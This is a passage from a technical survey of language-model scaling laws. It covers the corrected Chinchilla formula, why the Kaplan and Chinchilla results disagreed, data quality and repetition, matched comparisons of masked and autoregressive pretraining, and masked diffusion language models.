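Chinchilla did outperform Gopher. It scored 67.6% on MMLU, a collection of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, against Gopher's 60.0%, and did worse in only four subjects. On 62 tasks from the BIG-bench collection, it averaged 65.1% against Gopher's 54.4%. Chinchilla is also a quarter of Gopher's size, so it takes much less compute to run.

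The two models differed in more than their split of compute. Chinchilla used a better optimiser and a slightly different tokenizer and mix of text. Hoffmann and colleagues also warn that Chinchilla, trained on more than four times as much text, was more likely to have seen the test passages used to measure its loss. A smaller comparison is more convincing in this respect. For a budget of 10²¹ FLOP, they trained a 4.74-billion-parameter model, about the size Kaplan and colleagues' law gives, and a 2.80-billion-parameter model, about the size their own law gives. The smaller model finished with the lower loss.

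### Refitting the Chinchilla formula

Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter conflicted with the published formula, which implied about 70. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, traced the mismatch to mistakes in fitting the formula. They did not have the original data, so they recovered 245 of the runs from the positions and colours of the dots in one of the Chinchilla paper's charts, then refitted the formula without five outliers.

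They found two problems. The fitting program had averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them, which made the result so small that the program stopped before it reached the best fit. One of the Chinchilla paper's lead authors confirmed this. The paper also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which raises the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens.

A further clue was the precision of the published result. Hoffmann and colleagues had given an interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent on model size. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that an interval that narrow would take around 600,000 training runs. The corrected formula is

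L(N, D) = 1.817 + 482/N^0.348 + 2,085/D^0.366

Putting Gopher and Chinchilla into each version of the formula gives these predictions:

| Constants | Gopher size term | Gopher data term | Gopher loss | Chinchilla size term | Chinchilla data term | Chinchilla loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published, rounded | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.993 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.937 |
| Published, unrounded | 0.053 | 0.221 | 1.967 | 0.085 | 0.142 | 1.921 |
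| Refitted | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.000 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |

Chinchilla has a predicted advantage in every case, but the refit cuts it from 0.057 to 0.026. The refit also agrees better with DeepMind's choice of 70 billion parameters for Chinchilla. The best size for Chinchilla's compute is about 73 billion parameters with the refitted constants, compared with about 41 billion with the unrounded published ones. With the refitted constants, N grows as C^0.51, which is consistent with the training curves and the IsoFLOP sweep.

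So the correction strengthens the main finding of equal growth but changes the most frequently quoted numbers. The individual constants are still uncertain. For example, the standard error on B is 1,293, more than half the estimate.

### Why the two studies disagreed

Going from 10²¹ to 10²⁴ FLOP makes the best model about 155 times as large if its size grows as C^0.73, but only about 32 times as large if it grows as C^0.50. Hoffmann and colleagues reasonably suspected that the difference between the exponents came from how Kaplan and colleagues had set the learning rate, but two studies in 2024 found the main causes elsewhere. The learning rate sets how far each update moves the parameters, and developers usually lower it gradually over a run, which improves the final loss. Kaplan and colleagues had stretched one schedule over about 130 billion tokens for all their models, so a run that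 stopped early got almost none of the benefit.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, looked at how each team had counted parameters. Kaplan and colleagues left out the embeddings, while Hoffmann and colleagues counted everything. In a large model the choice hardly matters. In a small one it matters a great deal, as a relation that Pearce and Song fitted to the Chinchilla models shows:

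total parameters = N + 47,491 × N^(1/3), where N leaves out the embeddings

By this formula, embeddings make up 83% of a model with 1 million non-embedding parameters, about half of one with 10 million, and 3.5% of one with 1.5 billion. Going from 1 million to 10 million non-embedding parameters is a tenfold increase, but the whole model grows only 3.5-fold. Over a range of small models, ignoring embeddings therefore makes the best size seem to grow faster than it does.

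To check that this was enough to explain the gap, Pearce and Song used the Chinchilla formula to simulate training curves for 20 models in Kaplan and colleagues' size range, leaving embeddings out of the parameter counts. The exponent was 0.74 with the original Chinchilla constants and 0.78 with the refitted ones. They also trained five tiny models, the largest with 4.6 million parameters, and got an exponent of 0.49 when they counted embeddings and 0.74 when they didn't.

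In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) reproduced the earlier experiment with models from 5 million to 901 million parameters, then changed one part of the procedure at a time. The table gives the exponent on compute for the best model size after each change, on two collections of web text.

| Procedure | OpenWebText2 | RefinedWeb |
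|---|---|---|
| Close to the 2020 experiment | 0.864 | 0.835 |
| Count the last layer | 0.699 | 0.706 |
| Also shorten the warm-up | 0.603 | 0.602 |
| Also match learning-rate decay to each run | 0.574 | 0.571 |
| Tune settings for each model size, without decay | 0.518 | 0.497 |

The last layer turns the network's internal state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Ignoring this layer understates the compute by about 10% for the larger models and about 90% for the smallest.

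Warm-up is the start of training, when the learning rate rises from near zero. The 2020 experiment used about 1.6 billion tokens of warm-up for every model, which was more text than the smallest models needed in total. Those models had to train for longer than was otherwise worthwhile to get past the warm-up. This made the best amount of text look too high for small models, so it seemed to grow slowly as models got larger. The batches were also too large for small models, which got only a few hundred updates.

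Lowering the learning rate doesn't explain the disagreement. It changed the exponent only slightly, and the final row reaches 0.5 without it. It is still worth doing because it improves the loss.

The two explanations differ on how much of the gap came from counting, partly because they start from different figures. Porian and colleagues tried to reproduce the raw exponent of 0.88, while Pearce and Song tried to reproduce 0.73, the exponent after the 2020 team corrected for batch size. Counting the last layer closed somewhat less than half of the gap that Porian and colleagues studied. Both studies still support growth near C^0.50, and both found that small models caused the discrepancy.

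Keeping a setting fixed in a controlled experiment is fair only if it suits every model size equally well. Here, using the same warm-up and batch size for every model put the small models at a disadvantage and made the slope too steep.

Estimates of how fast loss falls with compute also differed. Kaplan and colleagues' raw exponent was 0.057, while the refitted Chinchilla formula gives 0.178, but the Chinchilla exponent applies only to the loss above the floor. When Pearce and Song simulated Chinchilla's losses at small scale, left out the embeddings and fitted a curve with no floor, they got 0.069, close to Kaplan and colleagues' figure.

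The two forms diverge at larger scales. Starting from Chinchilla's size and compute, the refitted formula implies that a well-allocated tenfold increase in compute removes about a third of the reducible loss, lowering the total loss by less than 3%. The older law implies a drop of 11%. The 11% figure therefore describes the 2020 experiments much better than training at the frontier.

### The quality of the text

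Different training data is another possible reason for the disagreement. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, found that the best balance between model size and amount of training text depended on the dataset, with cleaner text favouring larger models. The evidence that this caused the original gap is weak. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated their IsoFLOP sweep on a web collection called C4 and on computer code, and got exponents of 0.50 and 0.53. Porian and colleagues closed the gap on both of their datasets, including OpenWebText2, without changing the text. DeepSeek had reported a higher exponent of 0.578 on OpenWebText2, and Porian and colleagues suspect this was because DeepSeek's models saw the same text more than once.

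Text quality can change the best design for a new model. In *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026) made 23 datasets from the same web archive by filtering pages, removing near-duplicates or rewriting pages with a language model. They trained over 2,000 models, with 100 million to 8 billion parameters, and fitted a separate scaling law for each dataset. The coefficients and exponents differed between datasets, and the best number of tokens per parameter varied by orders of magnitude.

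Some of that spread may come from the fitting, since a fitting error alone moved Chinchilla's ratio from about 20 tokens per parameter to about 70. Even so, it would be unwise to treat the ratio of 20 as fixed. Ardalani and colleagues also found that the best dataset at a small scale was not always the best at a larger one, so a laboratory can't safely choose its training text by testing each option on one small model.

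When Ardalani and colleagues ranked the filtered datasets by their fitted constants, the rankings agreed only moderately from one kind of test text to another. Kaplan and colleagues had found that loss falls in parallel on different kinds of text, but they changed the size of the model and kept the training text the same. Changing the training text can help on one kind of test text and not on another.

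### Training on the same text again

The Chinchilla formula assumes that almost every token is new to the model. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) tested what happens when text is scarce and a model has to train on the same text repeatedly. They trained about 400 models with up to 8.7 billion parameters.

A few repeats did little harm. The largest model read 44 billion tokens four times and finished with a loss only 0.5% higher than the same model reading 178 billion tokens once. To describe longer repetition, Muennighoff and colleagues replaced D in the Chinchilla formula with an effective amount of data:

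D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and R* is a fitted constant of about 15. Training on the same text four times is worth about as much as training once on 3.7U new tokens, and training on it sixteen times is worth about 10.5U. More repeats can never raise the equivalent amount of new text above about 16U.

They made a similar correction for models that are very large for the available text. The extra parameters lost value faster than repeated tokens did, so it was better to increase the number of passes over the data somewhat faster than the number of parameters. In a test with 25 billion unique tokens, using 27% fewer parameters than the Chinchilla rule gives and training for more passes led to a lower loss with the same compute. Mixing in Python code could also double the effective amount of data, even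 when the test text was ordinary language.

The formula for D′ wrongly implies that more repetition never hurts. In practice, a model can start to memorise its training text, and its loss on new text then rises. Muennighoff and colleagues saw this in some runs, including one with 44 readings of the data. Kim, Kotha and colleagues also saw it in *Pre-training Under Infinite Compute*, and asked to what extent better training could prevent it with unlimited compute.

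In one experiment, researchers trained models on only 200 million tokens. With standard settings, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. They then increased weight decay, which discourages memorisation by pulling the parameters towards zero during training. The best weight decay for the largest models was about 30 times the usual value. With higher weight decay, and the other settings retuned for each model size, larger models again did consistently better.

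Training several models separately and averaging their predictions worked better still. Kim and colleagues estimate that, with an unlimited number of models of unlimited size, this approach could reach a loss for which standard training would need 5.17 times as much text. The best group they trained, five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, matched standard training on 3.75 times as much text. This is still a large gain, but it required training 7 billion parameters in total on only 200 million tokens, which is a lot of compute for so little text.

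Kim and colleagues trained a single 300-million-parameter model partly on text generated by a group of eight models, and it kept 83% of the group's improvement, so a developer doesn't have to run all eight afterwards. They tested their methods on up to 1.6 billion tokens and found similar gains. The largest recent training sets have thousands of times as many tokens, so the same multiple may not hold there.

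### Extrapolating beyond the experiments

Scaling laws are most useful at sizes nobody has trained yet, where they are also hardest to check. Kaplan and colleagues knew that their own laws had to fail eventually. Their compute law predicts that loss falls steadily as compute grows, but they recommend adding training text so slowly that the predicted loss would eventually be lower than their data law allows. The two laws start to contradict each other at around 10⁴ petaFLOP-days and a loss of about 1.7, though the compute figure could be off by a factor of ten in either direction.

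Llama 3.1 405B used over 40 times that much compute, but Meta trained it on far more text than the 2020 recipe called for, so it doesn't settle whether the collision was real. In Hoffmann and colleagues' results, the best model size seemed to grow more slowly at the highest compute budgets, so a straight-line extrapolation could overestimate the best size for future models.

More recent work questions the form of the Chinchilla formula itself. Because the formula simply adds the size term to the data term, doubling the text lowers the loss by the same amount in a small model as in a large one. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, examined 404 training runs and found that extra text helps larger models more. They suggest raising the sum of the two terms to a power:

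L(N, D) = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

If k is 1, this is the Chinchilla formula. Otherwise the benefit of more text depends on the size of the model, as in a joint formula that Kaplan and colleagues used in 2020.

Videau and colleagues tested both versions on runs they had kept out of the fitting. For models larger than any in the fit, the average error fell from 1.48% to 0.47%. In a separate set of experiments, the error on three much larger runs fell from 5.17% to 0.70%. For a loss near 2, a 5% error is about 0.1, well above the predicted difference between Gopher and Chinchilla. The improvement was smaller on the most distant runs in the first set, where the error only fell from 2.46% to 2.31%.

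The Chinchilla formula was least accurate for models trained on unusually small or large amounts of text for their size. This is a problem because developers now often train small models on far more text than the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. That ratio gives the lowest loss for a given amount of training compute but ignores the cost of running the model afterwards. A company that expects heavy use may prefer a smaller model trained on more text. Qwen3-1.7B, for example, was trained on about 21,000 tokens per parameter, a thousand times the Chinchilla ratio.

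"Scaling" first meant making models larger, but it now also includes collecting more text, choosing better text, adding reinforcement learning and letting a model reason for longer before it answers. The Kaplan and Chinchilla laws relate model size and the amount of text to pretraining loss, for a given kind of text. They don't predict how much a model gains from reinforcement learning or longer reasoning, or how much a lower pretraining loss improves performance on tasks.

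## Experiments that compare masked and autoregressive training for understanding text

Comparisons of published models, such as BERT and GPT-1, can't isolate the effect of the training objective. By 2025, decoders with 7 billion or more parameters led the rankings for text representation, but they had trained on far more text than most encoders, so the objective may not have contributed to their lead.

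Researchers can instead train pairs of models of the same size on the same text and fine-tune them on the same tasks. The models in a pair usually still differ in both attention and objective, so most of the experiments below measure the combined effect of both.

### Two early tests

In the BERT paper, Devlin and colleagues ran a small comparison of a masked model and a left-to-right model, both the size of BERT-Base and trained on BERT's text without the next-sentence exercise. The left-to-right model scored only half a point lower on film reviews (92.1% against 92.6%) and 1.8 points lower on MNLI (82.1% against 83.9%), but 9 points lower on MRPC (77.5% against 86.5%). The gap was largest on SQuAD, an earlier version of SQuAD 2.0 in which every question has an answer in the passage. The left-to-right model's F1 was 77.8, against 87.9 for the masked model.

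Part of the SQuAD gap arose because the left-to-right model could not attend to later tokens during fine-tuning either, so its representation of a word held no information about the words that followed. Adding a small, untrained bidirectional network raised its F1 to 84.9 but lowered its MRPC score further.

*What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?* (Wang, Roberts and colleagues, 2022) ran a much larger test, with decoders of 4.8 billion parameters and encoder-decoders of 11 billion. As with T5, the encoder-decoders' extra parameters added little compute. Every model was trained on 168 billion tokens of web text.

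Straight after pretraining, the ordinary autoregressive decoder did best, averaging 44.2% on about 30 tasks without worked examples, against 39.9% for an autoregressive encoder-decoder and 32.9% for guessing. This comparison left out masked models because they can't answer prompts without further training. The ranking reversed once the researchers fine-tuned every model on a broad mixture of tasks written as prompts. An encoder-decoder with masked pretraining then did best on tasks outside the mixture. Masking did not help by itself, since a decoder that had trained on masked text but could attend only to earlier tokens was among the worst.

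Wang and colleagues also took a decoder that had finished autoregressive training and switched it to masked training with attention in both directions. It needed only 51 billion tokens of masked training to match the loss of a masked model trained from scratch on 168 billion. After the multitask fine-tuning, it outscored a decoder trained only on next-token prediction for the full 219 billion tokens. Wang and colleagues did not test BERT-type encoders, which can output only as many tokens as they read and so suit few prompted tasks.

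### Encoders trained on 100 billion tokens

Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues trained 38 models of 210 million, 610 million and 1 billion parameters to fill that gap. In the main comparison, each model read the same 100 billion tokens of educational web pages in the same order. They then fine-tuned the models on 12 datasets, trying six learning rates with five random seeds each, which came to more than 15,000 runs. During fine-tuning, every model, including those pretrained autoregressively, could attend in both directions.

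The table gives average scores for autoregressive models and for masked models trained with a masking rate of 40%. Token classification means labelling the names of people, places and organisations in a text. Retrieval means ranking documents by their relevance to a query.

| Task | Objective | 210 million | 610 million | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Masked | 84.9 | 87.0 | 88.2 |
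| | Autoregressive | 82.8 | 83.6 | 82.7 |
| Question answering | Masked | 49.4 | 62.8 | 70.3 |
| | Autoregressive | 39.3 | 42.1 | 44.5 |
| Retrieval | Masked | 75.8 | 79.6 | 80.0 |
| | Autoregressive | 72.8 | 76.2 | 78.7 |
| Token classification | Masked | 92.1 | 92.2 | 92.5 |
| | Autoregressive | 92.2 | 92.7 | 92.5 |

Masked training did clearly better than autoregressive training on classification and question answering, and better by a smaller margin on retrieval. On token classification, the two performed equally well or the autoregressive model did slightly better, perhaps because recognising a name takes less context than answering a question.

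The gap between masked and autoregressive models changed differently with model size on each task. On retrieval it narrowed from 3.0 points to 1.3. On classification it grew from 2.1 to 5.5, mostly because of MNLI, while the gap on film reviews stayed below half a point. On question answering it grew from 10 points to 26, although Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues call this gap consistent across sizes. Most of that growth came from ReCoRD, a test of filling in a blank in a statement about a news passage, on which no autoregressive model scored above 5. On SQuAD the gap stayed between 8 and 10 points.

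The short fine-tuning probably exaggerates these widening gaps, so it would be a mistake to extrapolate them to larger models. The largest autoregressive model scored lower on MNLI than the middle one (71.9% against 75.5%), which is odd if pretraining alone decides the result. Each fine-tuning run used at most 32,000 examples, less than a tenth of MNLI's training set. From those examples, the autoregressive models had to learn to use the words to the right of each token, which they had never done before.

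A second set of matched models supports this reading. *Seq vs Seq* (Weller, Ricci and colleagues, 2025) trained the Ettin models, which are pairs of encoders and decoders at six sizes from 17 million to 1 billion parameters. Most pairs were trained on 2 trillion tokens, and the largest pair on about 667 billion. The models were fine-tuned on MNLI for one to four passes through the full training set.

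| Parameters | Masked, MNLI (%) | Autoregressive, MNLI (%) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 million | 79.5 | 77.6 | 1.9 |
| 32 million | 83.4 | 80.4 | 3.0 |
| 68 million | 87.0 | 83.9 | 3.1 |
| 150 million | 89.2 | 85.6 | 3.6 |
| 400 million | 91.3 | 88.2 | 3.1 |
| 1 billion | 91.8 | 89.9 | 1.9 |

The gap here is small and does not tend to grow beyond 150 million parameters. The longer pretraining may have helped, as well as the longer fine-tuning. Masked training still had a real advantage, since the 400-million-parameter encoder beat the 1-billion-parameter decoder.

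### Masking rates

In Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues' experiments, masking 50% of the tokens instead of 20% improved retrieval at every model size, by 2.3 to 2.8 points. On question answering, the smallest model did best at 20% and the largest at 40%.

The researchers conclude that larger models tend to benefit from higher masking rates, but the evidence is mixed. The 610-million-parameter model did best at 20% on everything except retrieval. The 1-billion-parameter model scored 62.0 on question answering at 30%, well below its 68.4 at 20% and 70.3 at 40%. They describe such results as a U-shaped curve, but they pretrained only one model per setting, so an unlucky run could explain the dip equally well. Their error margins account for variation between fine-tuning runs, but not between pretraining runs.

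Some smaller differences between the objectives depend on the masking rate. For example, the autoregressive model's lead on token classification at 610 million parameters disappears if the masked model trains with 20% of tokens masked instead of 40%.

### Faster early learning

Autoregressive training did better at first. The next table shows the scores of the two 610-million-parameter models at successive points in pretraining, with the masked model's score before the slash.

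| Tokens read | Classification | Question answering | Retrieval | Token classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 billion | 72.5 / 78.6 | 27.9 / 34.3 | 54.5 / 65.2 | 89.4 / 91.2 |
| 24 billion | 81.4 / 80.6 | 38.3 / 38.6 | 66.3 / 71.0 | 91.3 / 92.1 |
| 47 billion | 85.6 / 82.7 | 48.4 / 40.8 | 76.2 / 75.6 | 92.0 / 92.6 |
| 95 billion | 86.4 / 83.5 | 57.9 / 42.0 | 79.3 / 76.1 | 92.0 / 92.7 |

The likely reason is that the masked model made only 40% as many predictions from the same text. After reading 24 billion tokens, it had made fewer than 10 billion predictions but scored higher on all four kinds of task than the autoregressive model did after 12 billion predictions. A model seems to learn at least as much from a masked prediction as from an autoregressive one, though the masked model had used twice as much compute in this comparison.

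After autoregressive pretraining, fine-tuning scores also varied less with the choice of learning rate, which helps anyone who can't try six rates for each task.

### Autoregressive training first, masked training second

If autoregressive training is better early and masked training better late, it makes sense to use them in that order. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues tried this with the total number of steps held fixed. These are the scores for the 610-million-parameter model after 100 billion tokens:

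| Share of autoregressive steps | Classification | Question answering | Retrieval | Token classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 87.0 | 62.8 | 79.6 | 92.2 |
| 25% | 87.9 | 67.8 | 79.9 | 93.1 |
| 50% | 87.6 | 59.5 | 79.7 | 92.9 |
| 75% | 87.1 | 61.4 | 79.8 | 92.9 |
| 100% | 83.6 | 42.1 | 76.2 | 92.7 |

Models trained autoregressively for the first quarter of their steps and with masking for the rest did better on all four kinds of task than models trained only with masking. They also did better in seven of eight comparisons with shorter training, and the researchers saw the same trends at 1 billion parameters. Three quarters of the steps could be autoregressive with little drop in performance, except on question answering.

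The table overstates the gain because all the masked training here used a masking rate of 40%, which was not the best rate for a model of this size. The 25% schedule beats the best purely masked model for each task by only about 0.3 points on classification, retrieval and token classification, and by 2.8 on question answering. Each schedule was pretrained only once, so differences of 0.3 could be due to chance.

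In a separate experiment, finished models received another 52 billion tokens of masked training. The model first trained autoregressively then scored higher than the one trained only with masking on classification (88.4 against 87.5) and token classification, about the same on retrieval, and a point lower on question answering. A developer who already has a good decoder could therefore turn it into an encoder without training a new model from scratch.

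### When switching was not enough

The Ettin results look like a contradiction. Weller and colleagues took their finished decoders and gave them up to 50 billion tokens of masked training. They expected this to show whether the common practice of converting decoders into encoders was still worthwhile. On MNLI it achieved almost nothing:

| Model | MNLI, 400 million | MNLI, 1 billion | Retrieval, 400 million | Retrieval, 1 billion |
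|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | 91.3 | 91.8 | 42.2 | 43.4 |
| Decoder | 88.2 | 89.9 | 39.9 | 41.7 |
| Decoder after masked training | 87.6 | 89.0 | 41.4 | 43.2 |

The converted decoders did slightly worse on MNLI than the originals. On retrieval, conversion closed about two thirds of the gap with encoders at 400 million parameters and over 90% of it at 1 billion, even though the largest model got only a third as much masked training as the others. Weller and colleagues conclude that conversion is inferior to training an encoder from the start. This holds for classification, but on retrieval the converted model trails by only 0.1 points at 1 billion parameters.

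They suggest that the positive results at 100 billion tokens came from stopping early, before autoregressive training had lost its initial advantage. The shorter runs in Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues' study support this for retrieval, where the benefit of starting with 25% autoregressive training fell from 5.0 points after 12,000 steps to 0.3 after 42,000. But the benefit on question answering rose from 2.3 points to 5.0 over the same period, and the benefit on classification did not shrink either.

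A simpler explanation is that the two teams asked different questions. Both gave finished decoders about 50 billion tokens of masked training, but this followed 100 billion autoregressive tokens in one study and usually 2 trillion in the Ettin study. Masked training therefore made up about a third of the total in the first study and usually under 3% in Ettin. The Ettin team also hid only 15% of the tokens during conversion, so its models made about a third as many masked predictions as those in the other study. It then compared these models with encoders trained on 2 trillion tokens with masking. A short conversion can fail to catch up with such encoders even if a mixed schedule is the best use of a fixed budget.

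### An autoregressive detour

Touchent and de la Clergerie (2026), in *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining*, started with two encoders that had already finished masked training, ModernBERT and its French counterpart, and adapted them to biomedical text. They switched to next-token prediction, then returned to masked training for a tenth as many tokens. A control model used masked training throughout, on the same data and with the same compute.

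The detour raised the average score of the 150-million-parameter French model from 58.9 to 61.6, with gains on all eight tasks. The 350-million-parameter model rose from 63.0 to 64.2. In English the gains were only 0.3 to 0.8 points. The researchers' explanation is that ModernBERT had probably already seen biomedical text, so it had less to learn.

They also investigated why a temporary switch should help a model that never predicts next tokens in use. Their explanation is that feedback on every token reshapes the lowest layers of the network, which masked training changes much less. They tested it in three steps:

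1. They compared the internal representations of the detour model and the control, layer by layer. In the lowest eight layers, the two differed 5 to 44 times as much as two masked models that differed only in their random seed. Higher up, the ratio was close to 1.
2. They continued the final masked stage until it was as long as the detour. The difference remained.
3. They repeated the French detour with some layers frozen, so that training could not change them. Freezing the lowest eight during the detour cut the average from 61.6 to 59.3, which was statistically indistinguishable from the control. Freezing seven middle layers instead left it at 61.2.

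This is good evidence that the detour works through the lower layers, but it doesn't establish that dense feedback is the cause. A direct test would train a model autoregressively but score only 30% of its predictions, to match the control's masking rate. The researchers also didn't freeze the control's lower layers, so adapting to new vocabulary and subject matter may require changes to those layers under any training objective. Copying the detour model's lower layers into the control after training did not help, which suggests that the layers adapt to one another during training.

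The detour result is consistent with the Ettin result. One billion tokens of masked training restored a model that had previously been an encoder, but 50 billion did not turn a long-trained decoder into an equally good classifier.

### Scaling laws for both objectives

None of these text experiments comes near frontier scale. The largest runs used about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP by the 6ND rule, and Llama 3.1 405B used nearly 8,000 times as much. Matching the models makes it easier to attribute their differences to training, but it can't show whether a gap of two or three points on MNLI would persist at that scale. Testing that would require fitting scaling laws for both objectives side by side.

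Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Training Compute-Optimal Protein Language Models*, fitted such laws for proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids, of which there are 20 kinds, so a model can read it as text with a 20-letter alphabet. The team trained over 300 models with up to 10.7 billion parameters. For the laws they ran IsoFLOP sweeps at seven budgets, from 10¹⁸ to 10²¹ FLOP, on a collection of 194 billion distinct tokens. The best model size and amount of data grew with compute as follows:

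| Objective | Best N | Best D | Growth in N for 10 times the compute | Growth in D for 10 times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | C^0.578 | C^0.422 | 3.8 times | 2.6 times |
| Masked | C^0.776 | C^0.230 | 6.0 times | 1.7 times |

At 10²¹ FLOP, the best masked model has about 1.2 billion parameters and the best autoregressive model has about 1.7 billion. The two sizes are equal at around 10²² FLOP, and beyond that the best masked model should be larger. Cheng and colleagues suggest that masked training needs less extra data as compute grows because the model learns more from each sequence.

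Loss fell with compute C as C^−0.027 for autoregressive training and as C^−0.034 for masked training, so ten times the compute cut loss by 6.0% and 7.5% respectively. The larger drop doesn't show that masked training improves faster in any useful sense, because the two losses measure different predictions and the formulas have no term for irreducible loss.

The order of training mattered here too. Masked training reached a lower loss if autoregressive training came first, and the benefit grew from 0.025 for a model of 85 million parameters to 0.045 for one of 1.2 billion. In the opposite order, the benefit shrank almost to zero at 1.7 billion parameters. These figures leave out the compute used in the first stage. When Cheng and colleagues counted it, spending 10% to 20% of the total on autoregressive training worked best. The practical gain was small. With 20% autoregressive training, a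 470-million-parameter model scored 0.80 instead of 0.78 at predicting which parts of a protein touch, 0.66 instead of 0.65 at classifying its shape, and the same at predicting its fluorescence.

The autoregressive exponent of 0.578 is close to the values for text and equal to the one DeepSeek reported for OpenWebText2. Putting autoregressive training first also helps in both fields. The masked exponent of 0.776 is much less safe to apply to text, for three reasons.

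First, the exponent is uncertain even for proteins. Near the optimum, making a model 80% larger or 40% smaller changes the loss by no more than 0.01, so small errors in the measured losses can greatly change the estimated best size. In a direct comparison at equal compute, a 10.7-billion-parameter masked model had a perplexity of 10.21 on unfamiliar proteins, and a 2.8-billion-parameter model with nearly four times as much training had 10.33. *Are Protein Language Models Compute Optimal?* (Serrano, Ciudad and Molina, 2024) also found that the best size grows more slowly than compute, but any exponent below 1 would give this result.

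Second, repeated data may affect protein models differently from text models. When Cheng and colleagues trained 3-billion-parameter protein models for about 13 passes over a smaller database, the masked model overfitted severely. The autoregressive model did not, but it gained little. RoBERTa was trained on its text many times over with no sign of overfitting, although it was a much smaller model.

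Third, the masking rate was 15% at every model size. If the best rate does rise with model size, a fixed rate would favour some sizes over others, much as the fixed warm-up in Kaplan and colleagues' experiments put small models at a disadvantage. An IsoFLOP sweep on text that tuned the masking rate for each model size would better show how large a masked text encoder should be.

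## Experiments with masked models that generate text

BERT cannot write a text from nothing because it never learns to predict words when almost all of them are missing. A masked diffusion model learns to predict missing words at every masking rate, from almost none hidden to all hidden. The term "diffusion" comes from image generators that learn to remove random noise from pictures. In masked diffusion models, the noise consists of mask symbols.

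### Training and generation

Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, set out the usual training procedure. For each text, the program does the following:

1. It draws a masking rate t at random between 0 and 1.
2. It replaces each token with the mask symbol with probability t.
3. It runs the network, which can attend in both directions, and gets a prediction for every masked position.
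4. It adds up the negative log-probabilities of the correct tokens and divides the sum by t.

Dividing by t gives all masking rates equal weight. In a text of 1,000 tokens, a rate of 0.1 hides about 100 tokens, each weighted by 10, and a rate of 0.8 hides about 800, each weighted by 1.25, so both total about 1,000. On average the program hides half the tokens, so a masked diffusion model makes about half as many predictions per text as an autoregressive one.

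Generation reverses this process. To write 12 tokens in four passes, the program starts with 12 mask symbols after the prompt. The network predicts all 12 tokens, and the program keeps about three predictions and masks the rest again. The network then uses those three to help predict the other nine, the program keeps about three more, and so on. When the masking rate falls from t to s, each hidden token is revealed with probability (t − s)/t, which is 1/4, 1/3, 1/2 and 1 over the four passes in this example. In the theory, the positions to reveal are chosen at random, but most systems keep the network's most confident predictions.

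Revealing several tokens at once saves time but can produce mismatches such as "Hong Angeles". Using more passes reduces this risk. Revealing one token per pass removes it but also gives up most of the speed advantage.

### Why the bound overstates the loss

Averaged over masking rates and masks, the score from step 4 is an upper limit on the model's true loss for the text:

−log p(x) ≤ average of (1/t) × Σ −log p(xᵢ | altered text)

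The sum runs over the masked positions. Researchers call this the ELBO, for "evidence lower bound", because it bounds the log-probability from below and therefore the loss from above.

To see where the excess comes from, suppose the model reveals tokens one at a time in a random order. For any one order, the chain rule gives an exact probability for the text. The right-hand side of the formula is the average loss over all orders. But the probability of producing the text is the average of the probabilities for each order, and the loss calculated from that average is generally lower.

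If the model gives a two-word text probability 0.5 from left to right and 0.1 from right to left, the average probability is 0.3, so the true loss is 1.20. The average of the two losses is (0.69 + 2.30)/2 = 1.50, which is about 0.3 too high. The two figures would match if every order gave the same probability, but masked models' predictions tend to be inconsistent with one another, as Young and colleagues found in RoBERTa. Computing the true loss directly is infeasible for long texts because there are too many possible orders.

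### The sixteenfold gap

*Scaling up Masked Diffusion Models on Text* (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports the first IsoFLOP comparison of masked diffusion and autoregressive models. Both used the same text collection, tokenizer and network design, apart from the direction of attention and the extra mask symbol. As the compute budget rose from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOP, the loss fell at about the same rate for both, but the masked models needed about 16 times as much compute to reach a given loss. At each budget, the best masked model was about half the size of the best autoregressive model.

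The masked models performed better on tasks than this suggests. Nie and colleagues compared a masked model of 1.1 billion parameters with TinyLlama, an autoregressive model of the same size trained on the same data with equal compute. The masked model scored higher on four of eight tests of common sense and reading. It also handled reversed facts better than much larger autoregressive models, which often fail to complete "B is" with "A" after training on "A is B".

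*LLaDA MoE v2* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists published exponents for how the best model size grows with compute. For the setting that Nie and colleagues studied, the exponent is 0.634 for masked diffusion and 0.644 for autoregression. Two other studies of masked diffusion give 0.514 and 0.566, and Zhu and colleagues get 0.475 for mixture-of-experts models, measuring size by computation per token. All are well below the 0.776 that Cheng and colleagues found for masked protein models, so that figure probably does not apply to text, at least when the masking rate varies.

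### Revising the figure

Wang, He and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison in *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*, using ten kinds of model and about 1,700 training runs over the same range of budgets. They changed how they built and scored the models.

They scored text with an exact likelihood instead of the bound. At each step, the program finds the hidden position where the model is most confident, records the probability the model gives to the correct token there, and reveals that token. Multiplying the recorded probabilities gives a proper probability for the whole text, because the order depends only on tokens already revealed.

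They also trained models that generate blocks of, say, 32 tokens from left to right and use masked diffusion only inside each block. With a single network, training has to process both a clean and a masked copy of the text, which roughly doubles the compute. An encoder-decoder avoids most of this extra compute by giving the clean text to the encoder and the masked block to the decoder.

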